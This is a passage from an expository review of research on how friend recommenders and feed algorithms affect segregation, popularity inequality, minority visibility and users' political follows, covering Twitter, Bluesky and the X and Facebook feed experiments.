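Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which a user who accepts a suggestion drops an existing tie at random. Accepting leaves the user's own number of contacts unchanged, so older users do not pull ahead of later arrivals in the same way. In this version the delayed effect on inequality fades, as it does for clustering and same-group ties. Whether stopping a recommender makes a network more unequal thus depends on whether people add recommended contacts to their existing ones or swap them in. On a platform that lists old friendships indefinitely, adding is the more natural assumption for the friend list. Replacement may be closer to the truth for whom people actually talk to, because time is limited.

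### Triadic closure and segregation

Friend-of-friend suggestions can reduce segregation, even though friends of friends tend to be alike. Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) show why in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*. In a network where people favour their own group, two similar people with a shared contact have often connected already. The pairs who share a contact but haven't connected therefore include relatively many dissimilar people.

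In the simplest model of Abebe and colleagues, two people have a tie with probability $p$ if they are in the same group and $q$ if they are in different groups. For two large groups of equal size and few ties per person, the share of existing ties that cross groups is $q/(p+q)$. Two people with a shared contact are in different groups if exactly one of their ties to that contact crosses groups, which has probability $2pq/(p+q)^2$. This is larger than $q/(p+q)$ exactly when $p > q$. Adding a tie between a random pair who share a contact but are not yet tied therefore makes the network less segregated exactly when people favour their own group. Abebe and colleagues prove this for any number of large groups, whatever their relative sizes.

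That result comes from comparing the network with its state before the new tie formed. The sign can change if the comparison is with another tie that might have formed instead. The table shows the case where 70% of ties stay inside a group.

| The tie added | Chance that it crosses groups |
|---|---|
| One like the average existing tie | 0.30 |
| One between strangers who favour their own group by two to one | 0.33 |
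| One between two people with a shared contact | 0.42 |
| One between two random strangers | 0.50 |

Closure integrates this network more than leaving it alone does, but less than connecting random strangers would. If the strangers favour their own group by more than about 1.4 to 1, closure integrates the network more than connecting them would. Random strangers are the right baseline for a platform choosing between friend-of-friend and random suggestions. Measuring the platform's effect on its users requires a comparison with what they would have done without it, and people left to themselves seldom choose strangers at random. The run without recommendations in the Zhang model is a baseline of this second kind, since its newcomers favour their own group, and the friend-of-friend recommender lowered segregation relative to that run.

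Abebe and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a growing network. In their version of the Jackson–Rogers model, each newcomer first chooses $N_S$ people from its own group and $N_D$ from other groups, then adds $N_F$ friends of friends. A share $\alpha$ of those come through the newcomer's same-group friends. With two groups, the share of ties that cross groups settles at

$$\frac{N_D + (1-\alpha)N_F}{N_S + N_D + 2(1-\alpha)N_F}.$$

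A newcomer who makes ten ties without closure, eight of them in the same group, has a cross-group share of 0.20. Suppose instead that the first five ties form without closure, still split four to one, and the other five come from closure. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the share rises to 0.29. Closure raises the share here even though the number of ties is the same, because the ties it replaces would mostly have been within the group.

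The same model gives a formula for how quickly the effect of a temporary change fades. Suppose a platform briefly steers newcomers towards other groups when the network has age $T$, then stops. Without closure, the remaining effect on the cross-group share at a much later age $t$ is proportional to $(t/T)^{-1}$, because untreated newcomers dilute it. With closure, and the numbers above, the exponent is −0.7, so 20% of the effect remains when the network is ten times as old, instead of 10%. The effect fades more slowly because later arrivals copy the altered ties of earlier ones, the same process that made effects persist in the simulations with mediated ties.

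These results assume that people ignore a candidate's group when the candidate is a friend of a friend. Asikainen and colleagues assume instead that people favour their own group as strongly among friends of friends as among strangers, and find that closure amplifies segregation. Abebe and colleagues reran that model with the preference removed from the closure step only. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and users accept own-group candidates with probability 0.7 and others with probability 0.3. In the averaged equations, 70% of ties end up inside a group without closure. If half of all candidates are friends of friends, the share rises to 75% when the preference applies to them too, and falls to 61% when it does not.

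*Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily* (Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) compares unbiased and biased triadic closure in simulated networks of 5,000 people with a 20% minority. Unbiased closure reduced segregation, as Abebe and colleagues had found. Where people preferred their own group, biased closure left segregation unchanged, contrary to what Asikainen and colleagues found. One possible reason is that people in the newer model only add ties, while those in the older one keep replacing them, so a bias has many more chances to compound.

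Evidence is mixed on whether closure in real networks is biased or unbiased. Abebe and colleagues cite empirical work that supports unbiased closure. They also fitted their growing-network model to 1.5 million computer science papers and the citations between them, and estimated that closure accounts for only 3–5% of the integration between fields. Bachmann and colleagues fitted their model to three scientific collaboration and citation networks and found that the version with biased closure best explained the gender disparities. None of these datasets records suggestions from a social platform. In the Zhang simulations, same-group ties increased under both recommenders when users preferred similar candidates, so the finding that friend-of-friend suggestions integrate a network should not be applied to users who mainly accept people like themselves.

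### What the model leaves out

In the Zhang model, organic ties form only when a new user arrives. F can add A, but two existing users cannot become friends without a suggestion. The model therefore excludes ties like Ana's to Carla, whom she met through Ben, although such ties are probably common on any mature platform. Zhang and colleagues expect that allowing them could make the indirect effects larger. The effects could also be smaller, because a contact whom a user accepts and then ignores may introduce that user to hardly anyone. Mosleh, Eckles and Rand note that theory predicts more closure around strong ties, and Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on IBM's internal social network in which friend-of-friend suggestions had the highest acceptance rate but led to the least active ties.

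All the networks are synthetic and much smaller than a real platform, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to those on Facebook or LinkedIn, though the mechanism requires only that newcomers explore the contacts of people they meet. Each recommender uses one kind of information, while deployed systems combine shared contacts with similarity. Dantas Franco and colleagues consider the combined effects of the two to be poorly understood. The simulations also test how far before-and-after comparisons and A/B tests misjudge a recommender's effects.

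Neither recommender retrains. The similarity recommender has every user's true vector from the start, so it never has to infer it from behaviour. A deployed recommender that learns from the friendship graph would count F's tie to A as evidence of whom F likes, even though F found A only through an earlier suggestion.

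## How recommendations change popularity and group visibility

The simulations of mediated ties began from invented networks. The most direct evidence on popularity in a real network comes from Twitter, which launched its people recommender, "Who to Follow", on 30 July 2010 and extended it to all users within about a week. Each user saw three suggested accounts beside the timeline, often friends of friends. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) compared the four weeks before the rollout with the four weeks after. New follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. If the recommender caused the whole increase, as they argue, it accounted for about one new follow in five.

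Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before. The rate rose by about 15% for accounts with up to 10,000 followers and about 50% for those with more than 100,000, compared with about 20% overall.

### Why popular accounts gained more

An obvious guess is that Twitter suggested popular accounts out of all proportion to their following. Su and colleagues show that the gap can arise without this. They model a friend-of-friend recommender as a walk of two random steps, from user $i$ to an account that $i$ follows, then to an account which that account follows. Their model network fixes how many followers and follows everyone has and otherwise wires people together at random. The probability that the recommender suggests another user $j$ to $i$ is then

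$$\frac{d_j}{|E|}\,(1-\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i = \frac{d_i/f_i}{|E|-1},$$

where $d_j$ is the number of followers $j$ has, $f_i$ is the number of accounts $i$ follows and $|E|$ is the number of follows in the whole network. The correction $\varepsilon_i$ is tiny. In a network of a million follows, it is about one in a million for somebody with as many followers as follows. An account that holds 1% of all follows therefore gets about 1% of all suggestions, because under random wiring the last step of the walk is equally likely to land on any follow in the network.

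Twitter's logs for one week of October 2015 come close to the theorem's prediction, even though real networks are not random and Twitter ranked its candidates instead of choosing them at random. Across accounts with anywhere from a handful of followers to more than ten million, the number of suggestions per existing follower differed by at most a factor of two. It was lowest for the most popular accounts, probably because Twitter had by then adjusted its algorithm to recommend them less.

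Suggestions proportional to follower counts add the same number of percentage points to every account's daily growth rate. Before the launch, natural growth was about 0.1% a day for accounts with over a million followers and about 0.3% for accounts with 100 to 1,000. Adding 0.05 percentage points to both, for example, would raise these rates to about 0.15% and 0.35%.

| | Over a million followers | 100 to 1,000 followers |
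|---|---|---|
| Daily growth without suggestions | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Daily growth with suggestions | 0.15% | 0.35% |
| Increase in growth | 50% | 17% |

Su and colleagues prove the general case in a short lemma. Let $g(x)$ be the number of new followers that an account with $x$ followers gains naturally, and let suggestions add $cx$ more. The ratio of growth with suggestions to growth without them is

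$$\frac{g(x)+cx}{g(x)} = 1 + c\,\frac{x}{g(x)},$$

which rises with $x$ whenever $g$ is positive and concave, meaning that each additional follower brings in fewer new ones than the last. One reason for the concavity is that the audiences of popular accounts overlap. An account with 1,000 followers typically had about a million distinct followers of followers, or 1,000 for each follower. An account with a million followers had only about ten million, or ten for each.

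The table shows that smaller accounts still grow faster in percentage terms after the launch, although Su and colleagues call their result "rich get richer". Natural growth was shifting the network's follows towards smaller accounts. A recommender that distributes new follows exactly in proportion to existing ones doesn't change any account's share, so it slows that shift without reversing it.

Users' choices can make recommended follows more concentrated among popular accounts. In the 2015 logs, users were more than three times as likely as average to follow a suggested account if it was among the most popular. Suggestions per follower differed by at most a factor of two, so the most popular accounts gained at least one and a half times as many recommended follows per existing follower as the average. This may be because users recognize the names, or because Twitter has more data about well-known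 accounts and can match them to users more accurately.

The effect on the whole network was modest. Accounts with up to 10,000 followers received 75% of new follows in the two weeks before the launch and 71% in the two weeks after the rollout. The share of new follows that were mutual fell from 38% to 36%, because famous accounts rarely follow back. The share that closed a triangle rose from 72% to 75%, and the median number of triangles that a new follow closed rose from five to seven.

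These figures cover a single launch over a few weeks, so they provide little evidence about the closed loop. An account that grows by 0.15% a day is only about 4% larger after four weeks, so the suggestions it receives have hardly changed. Su and colleagues caution that some of the extra follows would have happened later anyway, a weakness of any before-and-after comparison. They also point out that without an algorithm, users might have turned to published lists of accounts to follow, which could have favoured the famous even more.

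Bluesky, a newer microblogging platform, later offered such lists as "starter packs". Any user can put together a pack of up to 150 accounts, which others can follow with one click. Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, traced about 309 million follows to starter packs in the second half of 2024, a fifth of all follows on the platform. After four weeks, listed accounts had gained 85% more new followers than similar unlisted accounts. Accounts that ended up on many lists had already been more popular before the feature existed, and their lead widened afterwards. People chose these accounts, so cumulative advantage can arise without an algorithm. Balduf and colleagues matched accounts on followers, age and activity, but could not match them on everything that makes a person worth listing. They calculate that the effect would remain even if an unmeasured difference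 changed the odds of being listed threefold.

### Popularity in trained models and random lists

A recommender that learns from data can also favour popular users without any instruction to do so. Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2023), in *Networked Inequality*, studied graph convolutional networks, a common kind of graph neural network. For two users in the same social group, they proved that the expected score is approximately

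$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx C\sqrt{d_i\, d_j},$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ count contacts inside the group. The approximation holds when the groups are nearly separate from each other and well connected internally. A candidate with four times as many contacts as another then gets twice the score. That is a weaker dependence than the proportional one at Twitter, but a score is not a probability. If a platform shows only the three highest scores, a small advantage can win a place on the list every time.

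The bias comes from how the network combines the vectors of a user's contacts. It divides each vector by the square root of the product of two numbers, the user's number of contacts and that contact's own number. Subramonian and colleagues found that the bias may be absent in a variant that divides only by the user's number. Their result covers a single round of scoring, so it shows how a trained model can start a feedback loop but not how large the effect would become over repeated rounds.

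Researchers often use random suggestions as a neutral baseline, which can be a mistake. In *Random Isn't Always Fair*, Bower, Lum and colleagues at Twitter (2022) give an example with ten users and ten accounts, A to J. Each user has a shortlist of four accounts and looks only at the first one shown. When the shortlists are ranked by relevance, each has a different account in first place, so every account is seen exactly once. But J is on all ten shortlists, mostly in last place. If the platform shuffles each list, J has a one-in-four chance of coming first on each, so 2.5 users see it on average. Six of the other accounts are each seen by fewer than one user on average. Bower and colleagues explain that such imbalances occur in practice because platforms top up short candidate lists with popular accounts.

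Friend-of-friend lists have the same problem, since they can't recommend an account that has no followers. Content ranking can also add to the advantage. In the simulations in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026), ranking posts by popularity within the follower network moved visibility to creators who were already well connected.

### Twenty rounds of suggestions

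These advantages may compound when accepted suggestions feed into the next ones. Fabbri and colleagues started with 500,000 users of Tuenti, a social network once popular in Spain, and counted a tie when one user had posted on another's wall. They split these users into two groups by age, the smaller making up 30%. They then relabelled users and rewired ties to make four more networks with different group sizes and levels of homophily. One has a heterophilic minority, whose members connect with each other less often than chance would predict.

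The researchers compared four ways of recommending links over 20 rounds: a random choice among friends of friends, Adamic–Adar, the refitted collaborative filter, and SALSA, a random-walk method that Twitter used as the basis for Who to Follow. They measured a group's exposure as its share of all suggestions.

Inequality in followers grew in both groups on every network, quickly under SALSA and the collaborative filter and far more slowly under Adamic–Adar and random choice. On the network with a homophilic minority of 10%, the most-followed 1% of that minority, about 500 of its 50,000 members, received more than 75% of the group's exposure after five rounds. Where the minority was heterophilic, the concentration was strongest in the majority, and after 15 rounds the recommender suggested only the top 3% of that group. Under Adamic–Adar, about a fifth of users received 75% of the exposure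 throughout.

Homophilic minorities gained exposure as groups, and two-step paths help explain why. In the network with the 10% minority, majority users have no preference, so 10% of their ties go to the minority, while minority users direct half of their ties to their own group. If everyone has the same number of outgoing ties, a random two-step path ends at a minority user with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.14$ when it starts from the majority, and $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ when it starts from the minority. Averaged over all users, about 16% of paths end at the minority, which is more than its 10% share of users and the 14% of existing ties that point to it. Accepted suggestions therefore raise the minority's share of ties, and the next round starts from that higher share.

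The same calculation for all four altered networks agrees with the direction of the simulated results:

| Minority's share of users | Minority's ties inside its group | Majority's ties inside its group | Two-step paths ending at the minority | Minority's exposure in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 16% | Above its share of users, and rising |
| 45% | 95% | 55% | 79% | Above its share of users, and rising |
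| 30% | 90% | 90% | 37% | Above its share of users, and rising |
| 30% | 5% | 70% | 24% | Below its share of users, and falling slightly |

A heterophilic minority gets little exposure because its members form ties outside the group and the majority does not form enough ties to the minority to compensate. The calculation explains the low exposure in that network, but not why it then falls slightly further.

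SALSA and the collaborative filter also had the largest effects on group exposure. Under the collaborative filter, exposure changed quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, whereas SALSA was still widening the disparity after 20 rounds.

Fabbri and colleagues also varied how simulated users responded to recommendations. Some always took the top suggestion, some picked one at random, and some favoured higher positions on the list. These differences had little effect on the results, but none of the users' choices depended on who the suggested person was. On Twitter, users strongly preferred popular accounts, so how real users respond might matter more than it did in these simulations.

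### Why another simulation found minorities losing visibility

The results for minorities look worse in *Link recommendations*. Ferrara and co-authors generated networks of 1,000 users, in which users follow others in proportion to popularity and group preference. They varied each group's homophily from complete avoidance of its own members to complete preference for them. In each of 30 steps, every user accepted the top suggestion and dropped one existing follow at random. A user who starts with 30 follows would replace about 63% of them over the 30 steps.

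Four of the five algorithms made follower counts more unequal: personalised PageRank, a version of Who to Follow, a two-hop rule that counts friend-of-friend paths, and a rule that suggests people who follow the same accounts as the user. Users unfollow at random, so popular accounts lose followers in proportion to how many they have, and the growing inequality must come from the suggestions. The fifth, node2vec, learns a vector for each user from random walks and suggests people with similar vectors. It reduced inequality, perhaps because two users can occupy similar positions in a network without either being popular.

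Visibility here means a minority's share of the top 10% of users by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to follows from important users. For personalised PageRank, Who to Follow and the two-hop rule, the typical change in visibility was close to zero, but large losses were more common than large gains. The rule based on shared follows caused big changes in both directions. Node2vec caused the smallest and most balanced changes.

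Part of the disagreement with Fabbri and colleagues comes from what "homophilic" means. Fabbri and colleagues set the share of ties that stay inside each group, while Ferrara and co-authors set a preference for one's own group, so the share also depends on group size. At a preference of 0.8, a user gives people in their own group four times the weight of others. When both groups have that preference and are equally popular, majority users keep 90% of their ties inside the group, but minority users keep only 63% because they have fewer people in their own group to choose from.

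| Both groups homophilic, minority of 30% | Minority's ties inside its group | Ties pointing to the minority | Two-step paths ending at the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Fabbri and colleagues | 90% | 34% | 37% |
| Network in *Link recommendations*, preference of 0.8 | 63% | 26% | 23% |

Friend-of-friend suggestions would therefore raise the minority's share of ties in one network and lower it in the other, although both studies describe the groups as homophilic. This agrees with Ferrara and co-authors' results. When both groups had a preference of 0.8, the three path-based algorithms shifted ties towards the majority. When the minority's preference was 0.9 and the majority's was 0.7, the same algorithms could increase both the ties within the minority and the minority's visibility.

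Under those three algorithms, the minority lost the most visibility in networks where both groups were heterophilic. In such networks, majority users mostly follow the minority, which begins with more than its share of top positions. A fall in visibility there can mean that the minority lost an initial advantage, which can't be seen in the average over all networks.

The two outcome measures can also give different results for the same network. If nearly all of a minority's new suggestions go to a few of its members who are already in the top 10%, its exposure rises but its number of top positions stays the same. Fabbri and colleagues found this kind of concentration. In *Link recommendations*, some minorities gained ties among themselves but lost visibility. Researchers who claim that recommenders help or harm minorities therefore have to specify whether they mean suggestions, ties or top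 positions, and whether the benefit reaches ordinary members of the group.

In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) concludes more broadly that inequality in a network can emerge from how an algorithm's objective interacts with the network's structure, even without biased data or poor predictions.

### Fairness rules that do not stop the gap

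If recommendations widen a gap between groups, a platform could require equal treatment in every list. Akpinar and colleagues tested this in a simulation where 35% of users belonged to a minority and majority users began with 30% more contacts on average. Without any intervention, that lead doubled to 60% over 2,500 steps, and the majority received 75.5% of exposure although it made up 65% of users.

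The researchers then required that members of both groups get equal exposure on average, with higher positions on a list counting for more. The majority's share of exposure fell to 66.3%, but the gap in contacts kept growing, though more slowly. Minority users finished with only about two more contacts on average than without the rule.

A stricter rule equalised expected new connections instead of exposure, because users were more likely to accept majority candidates. It worked as intended for the people being recommended, with majority users making up 65.4% of accepted candidates. But each accepted suggestion also gives the recipient a new contact. Counting both ends, the majority gained 68.7% of new contacts, which implies that majority users were the recipients of about 72% of accepted suggestions. They had more contacts, so they received lists more often and accepted more of what they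 saw, and neither rule removed this advantage.

Even without it, equal exposure may not be enough. Akpinar and colleagues analysed a simpler model in which each newcomer forms exactly one tie, so nobody has an advantage as a recipient. A fraction $r$ of newcomers belongs to the minority. Under the equal-exposure rule, a suggestion is also a minority user with probability $r$, and the newcomer accepts someone from their own group with probability $p$ and someone from the other group with probability $1-p$. If a suggestion fails, the newcomer gets another. When both groups have the same $p$, the minority's long-run share of all contacts is

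$$\alpha = \frac12\left[\,r + r\,\frac{rp}{rp+(1-r)(1-p)} + (1-r)\,\frac{r(1-p)}{r(1-p)+(1-r)p}\right].$$

The first term counts the newcomers' own ends of their ties. The other two count the ties that minority and majority newcomers, respectively, form with members of the minority.

With $r = 0.35$ and $p = 0.7$, the minority has 33.3% of contacts under equal exposure, or 7% fewer per person than the majority. Without this rule, suggestions are proportional to current contacts, and the minority has 32.2%, or 12% fewer per person. Equal exposure stops current contacts from affecting suggestions, but people still respond to those suggestions according to their preferences.

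Akpinar and colleagues prove that a rule can achieve equality in this model if it keeps adjusting the mix of suggestions to the minority's current share of contacts, the quantity it is meant to control. The rule alone would not remove the recipients' advantage in the fuller simulation. De Pasquale and colleagues likewise conclude that no fairness intervention helps in every system, because the right choice depends on the system's feedback.

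How much the gap grows in these simulations depends on assumptions about how people behave. The researchers chose the weights in their acceptance formula rather than estimating them from data. They also acknowledge that people with very large networks might stop looking at suggestions, which would shrink the advantage of well-connected recipients.

### When people's opinions also change

Age and gender groups stay the same while a recommender operates, but groups based on opinion can form or dissolve. Dantas Franco and colleagues model this by letting each user's opinion $x_i$ move towards those of their contacts as the recommender rewires the network. In each step, every user $i$ receives one new contact $j$, drawn with probability

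$$\rho\, H_{ij} + (1-\rho)\, S_{ij}.$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is proportional to the number of shared contacts raised to the power $\eta$, and $H_{ij}$ is proportional to the distance between the two opinions raised to the power $-\beta$, apart from a little noise in both. The weight $\rho$ sets the balance between opinion and structure, and the exponents set how selective the recommender is. A candidate with four shared contacts is about eight times as likely to appear as one with two when $\eta = 3$, and about twice as likely when $\eta = 1$. The user always accepts the recommendation and drops an old contact at random.

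With the opinion settings used here, people on any connected network that stays fixed or rewires at random come to agree, so any lasting division in the model comes from the recommender. When both exponents were high, opinions polarised whatever the value of $\rho$, but the network structure differed. Recommending mainly by opinion split users into two camps of about equal size with no ties between them. Recommending mainly by shared contacts produced one tightly connected majority and many small communities cut off from it. In that second network, people with a minority view lose rank, and no path of friends connects the majority to them.

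Combining opinion matching with shared contacts sometimes worked better than using either alone. With strong selection by opinion, a weak dependence on shared contacts ($\eta$ below about 0.4) and a weight $\rho$ between 0.5 and 0.75 kept the network connected and opinions moderate, with neither side dominant. A shared contact can link people who disagree, so relying partly on shared contacts preserves links that pure opinion matching would cut. These values come from simulations of small networks in which nobody refuses a suggestion, so a platform could not copy them as settings.

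### Fixed rules, refitted models and missing organic ties

Most of the repeated-round results, including those on opinions, come from feedback loops in which the recommendation rule stays fixed. Only the collaborative filter and node2vec fit their parameters to the changing network. The collaborative filter increased inequality in followers about as much as SALSA, a fixed rule, while node2vec reduced it. Concentration can therefore occur without retraining, and retraining does not always produce it. Isolating the effect of retraining would require running the same model with and without it.

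None of the four repeated-round studies includes organic growth, and the Twitter data suggest that this omission matters. If the rise in follows measures the recommender's effect, about four in five new follows would have formed without it even just after the launch. Organic growth was also proportionally faster for small accounts than for the largest ones. Without this growth to offset the recommender's bias toward popular users, inequality probably grows too fast in the simulations. But leaving out organic ties can also make inequality grow too slowly, because it leaves out mediated ties, which extend the recommender's effect beyond the ties it suggests.

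## How feeds change whom people follow

Content recommenders also change whom people follow. Suppose Ana's feed shows her a post by Dev, a stranger, and she follows him. She will now see Dev's posts even if she switches to a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts she follows, newest first. The tie counts as organic because the platform recommended Dev's post, not his account, but Ana probably would not have formed it without the algorithm.

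### From a post to a follow

X (2026) describes its "For You" feed as a mix of posts from accounts the user follows and posts that a learned retrieval system finds from other accounts. A single model then ranks all of them. Chronological feeds also show users some accounts they don't follow, through reposts, so an algorithmic feed increases exposure that already exists. In data from Twitter before it became X, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) counts about 4,800 accounts in participants' chronological feeds that they did not follow and 7,400 that they did.

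Data from Bluesky give an idea of how often users follow an author after interacting with a post from outside their network. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (Failla, Mesina and Rossetti, 2026) analysed 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from February to September 2023. In about a quarter of these interactions, the user did not follow the author, and no account the user followed had shared the post. These interactions involved 22 million user–author pairs. In 8.4% of the pairs, the user followed the author within 30 days, usually within the first week. Bluesky's default feed is chronological, so these figures mostly describe discovery with little help from an algorithm.

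The rate at which users followed an author after reacting to a post was 11.9% if they already followed someone who followed the author, and 3.3% otherwise. Failla and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for how active and well connected each user was. Their counts imply that about 84% of these follows went to authors who were already two steps away. Each of those follows closed a triangle, so discovery through content often ends in triadic closure too. The share of all viewers who follow an author must be lower, because these rates cover only people who reacted to a post. The data are also observational, so they cannot show how many of the follows a different feed would have prevented.

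### The experiment on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this in an experiment run without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after, and 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

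Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments. One moved about half of the chronological users to the algorithmic feed, and the other moved about half of the algorithmic users to the chronological feed. In each, the comparison group was the people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

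After the seven weeks, the researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who had shared their usernames. They used Llama 3, a language model, to classify the followed accounts by political leaning and type. The last two columns of the table give each group's average on the study's measure of following.

| Feed before | Assigned feed | Participants | With follow lists | Following of conservative accounts | Following of political activists |
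|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 | 286 | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 580 | 270 | 11.7% | 14.4% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 1,918 | 924 | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 1,841 | 907 | 10.0% | 11.8% |

Switching the algorithm on increased users' following of conservative political activists by about 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.32). Their following of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any type of account. The estimate for conservative activists was −0.01 standard deviations (P = 0.79), which implies an interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.06. This interval excludes a fall as large as the estimated rise of 0.18, but it includes a fall of 0.05, the lower end of the interval for switching on.

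A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that each of several hundred participants would have seen in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological feed. For the same user, conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 1.0 point more common. The two feeds differ in both which posts are eligible and how they are ordered, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) also points out in an audit of X. These figures therefore combine the effects of both differences.

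More exposure did not always lead to more follows. The algorithm raised the share of posts from liberal activists by 3.1 percentage points and from conservative activists by 2.8, but users followed more conservative activists only. The algorithm also cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11%, but users did not follow fewer news outlets. If people add accounts when they see more of them but seldom drop accounts when they see less of them, a change of feed will have a lasting effect on whom they follow.

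Political attitudes showed the same asymmetry. Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off had no significant effect. Neither change affected party identification or affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters). Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects on opinions are small by the usual conventions but emerged after only seven weeks, while many people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

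### Comparing chronological feeds only

Following more conservative accounts affects a user's later recommendations only if it changes what the user sees. Algorithmic feeds reflect both the user's follows and the algorithm's selection, so Gauthier and colleagues compared only chronological feeds to isolate the effect of follows. The browser extension could record a participant's chronological feed regardless of which feed the participant had used during the experiment.

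A chronological feed has no ranking model and shows only posts and reposts from accounts the user follows. Any difference between the chronological feeds of two randomly assigned groups must come from whom they follow or from chance. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those whom the researchers switched to the algorithm ended up with a higher share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who were not switched. The difference was 9.0 points, or 60%. The share of posts from conservative activists was also higher, by 6.1 points, or 28%. In the other experiment, switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these measures.

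Chance differences between the groups probably don't explain the result, because their chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end. If they were split between the feeds in the same proportions as the full sample, about 145 had started on the chronological feed.

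The effect on the posts people see can be larger than the effect on their follow lists, because a chronological feed shows more posts from accounts that post often. Suppose Ana follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, 15 of them conservative. She then adds five conservative activists who each post three times a day. Conservative accounts rise from 15% to 19% of her follow list, but their posts rise from 15% to 26% of her feed.

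### Why switching off can show no effect

The asymmetry makes sense once the follow list is part of the model. Let $c(G)$ be the conservative share of posts in a user's chronological feed, given the follow list $G$. Let $a$ be the number of points that the algorithm adds to this share while it is on. A user who has never had the algorithm has the list $G_0$, and some time with the algorithm turns it into $G_1$. The two experiments then measure

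$$\text{on} = \big[c(G_1) + a\big] - c(G_0) = a + \big[c(G_1) - c(G_0)\big],$$

$$\text{off} = c(G_1) - \big[c(G_1) + a\big] = -a.$$

Switching the algorithm on has a direct effect and an indirect effect through the follows it leads to. Switching it off removes only the direct effect, because the user keeps those follows in $G_1$.

The results from X allow a rough estimate of both effects. An increase of 9.0 points, or 60%, implies a starting share of about 15%, so $c(G_0) = 15$ and $c(G_1) = 24$. The direct difference between the feeds was about 3 points. If the two effects simply add up, switching on in the first experiment raises the share by 12 points, from 15% to 27%, and switching off in the second lowers it by 3 points, to 24%.

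An open-loop reading ignores the effect of new follows on the feed. It sets $c(G_1) = c(G_0)$, so the two experiments must give equal and opposite results. A researcher who ran only the switch-off test and made this assumption would conclude that the algorithm accounts for 3 points, a quarter of its effect in this example. If the outcome were an opinion, a 3-point change might not affect it measurably, and the researcher could conclude that the algorithm has no effect at all. The same thing happened in the simulations where people recommenders stopped partway through, because the ties they had mediated kept the network from returning quickly to its natural course.

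The equations keep follow lists fixed after the switch. Over years, people may unfollow accounts that no longer interest them, which would increase the switch-off effect. Seven weeks is probably too short to see much of this.

A simulation can have the same limitation as a switch-off experiment. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to five years of retweets of politicians and news outlets on Italian Twitter. They then simulated a change to a chronological feed, in which users see only accounts they retweeted in the previous month. Attention spread across more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. But each simulated month started from real retweets made on Twitter as it was, and simulated users could lose relations but never gain them. The simulation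 therefore estimates what would happen in the month after a switch, not what the debate would have looked like if Twitter had always had a chronological feed.

### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known switch-off experiment, published by Guess and colleagues in *Science* in 2023, took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. It had 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). For three months, a randomly chosen group had a chronological feed while the rest kept the algorithmic one. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet polarisation,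 knowledge of the election and political participation did not differ significantly between the groups.

Participants entered the experiment with the friends, pages and groups they had gathered under the algorithmic feed, so the comparison measures only $-a$. Many nonetheless took the null result to mean that feed algorithms have little influence on politics. In UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, the two academics who led the wider project, suggest possible reasons for the result: three months may have been too short, people have other sources of information, or the platforms had already been around for decades. Gauthier and colleagues develop the last explanation into a specific mechanism, in which early exposure to the algorithm changes whom people follow and those follows persist.

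This mechanism can explain only part of the null result. On X, affective polarisation did not change when researchers switched the algorithm on. If the same was true on Facebook, inherited ties are not needed to explain why switching it off had no effect on affective polarisation there. They are a more plausible explanation for the null result on opinions about current issues, which did change on X when the algorithm was switched on. Testing this directly on Facebook would require knowing which friendships and page follows the algorithm had led to.

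Guess and colleagues had another explanation that also involves the network. Iyer reports that participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic, and those algorithmic feeds may have affected what the friends shared. This form of interference would make the two groups more alike than if they used separate platforms.

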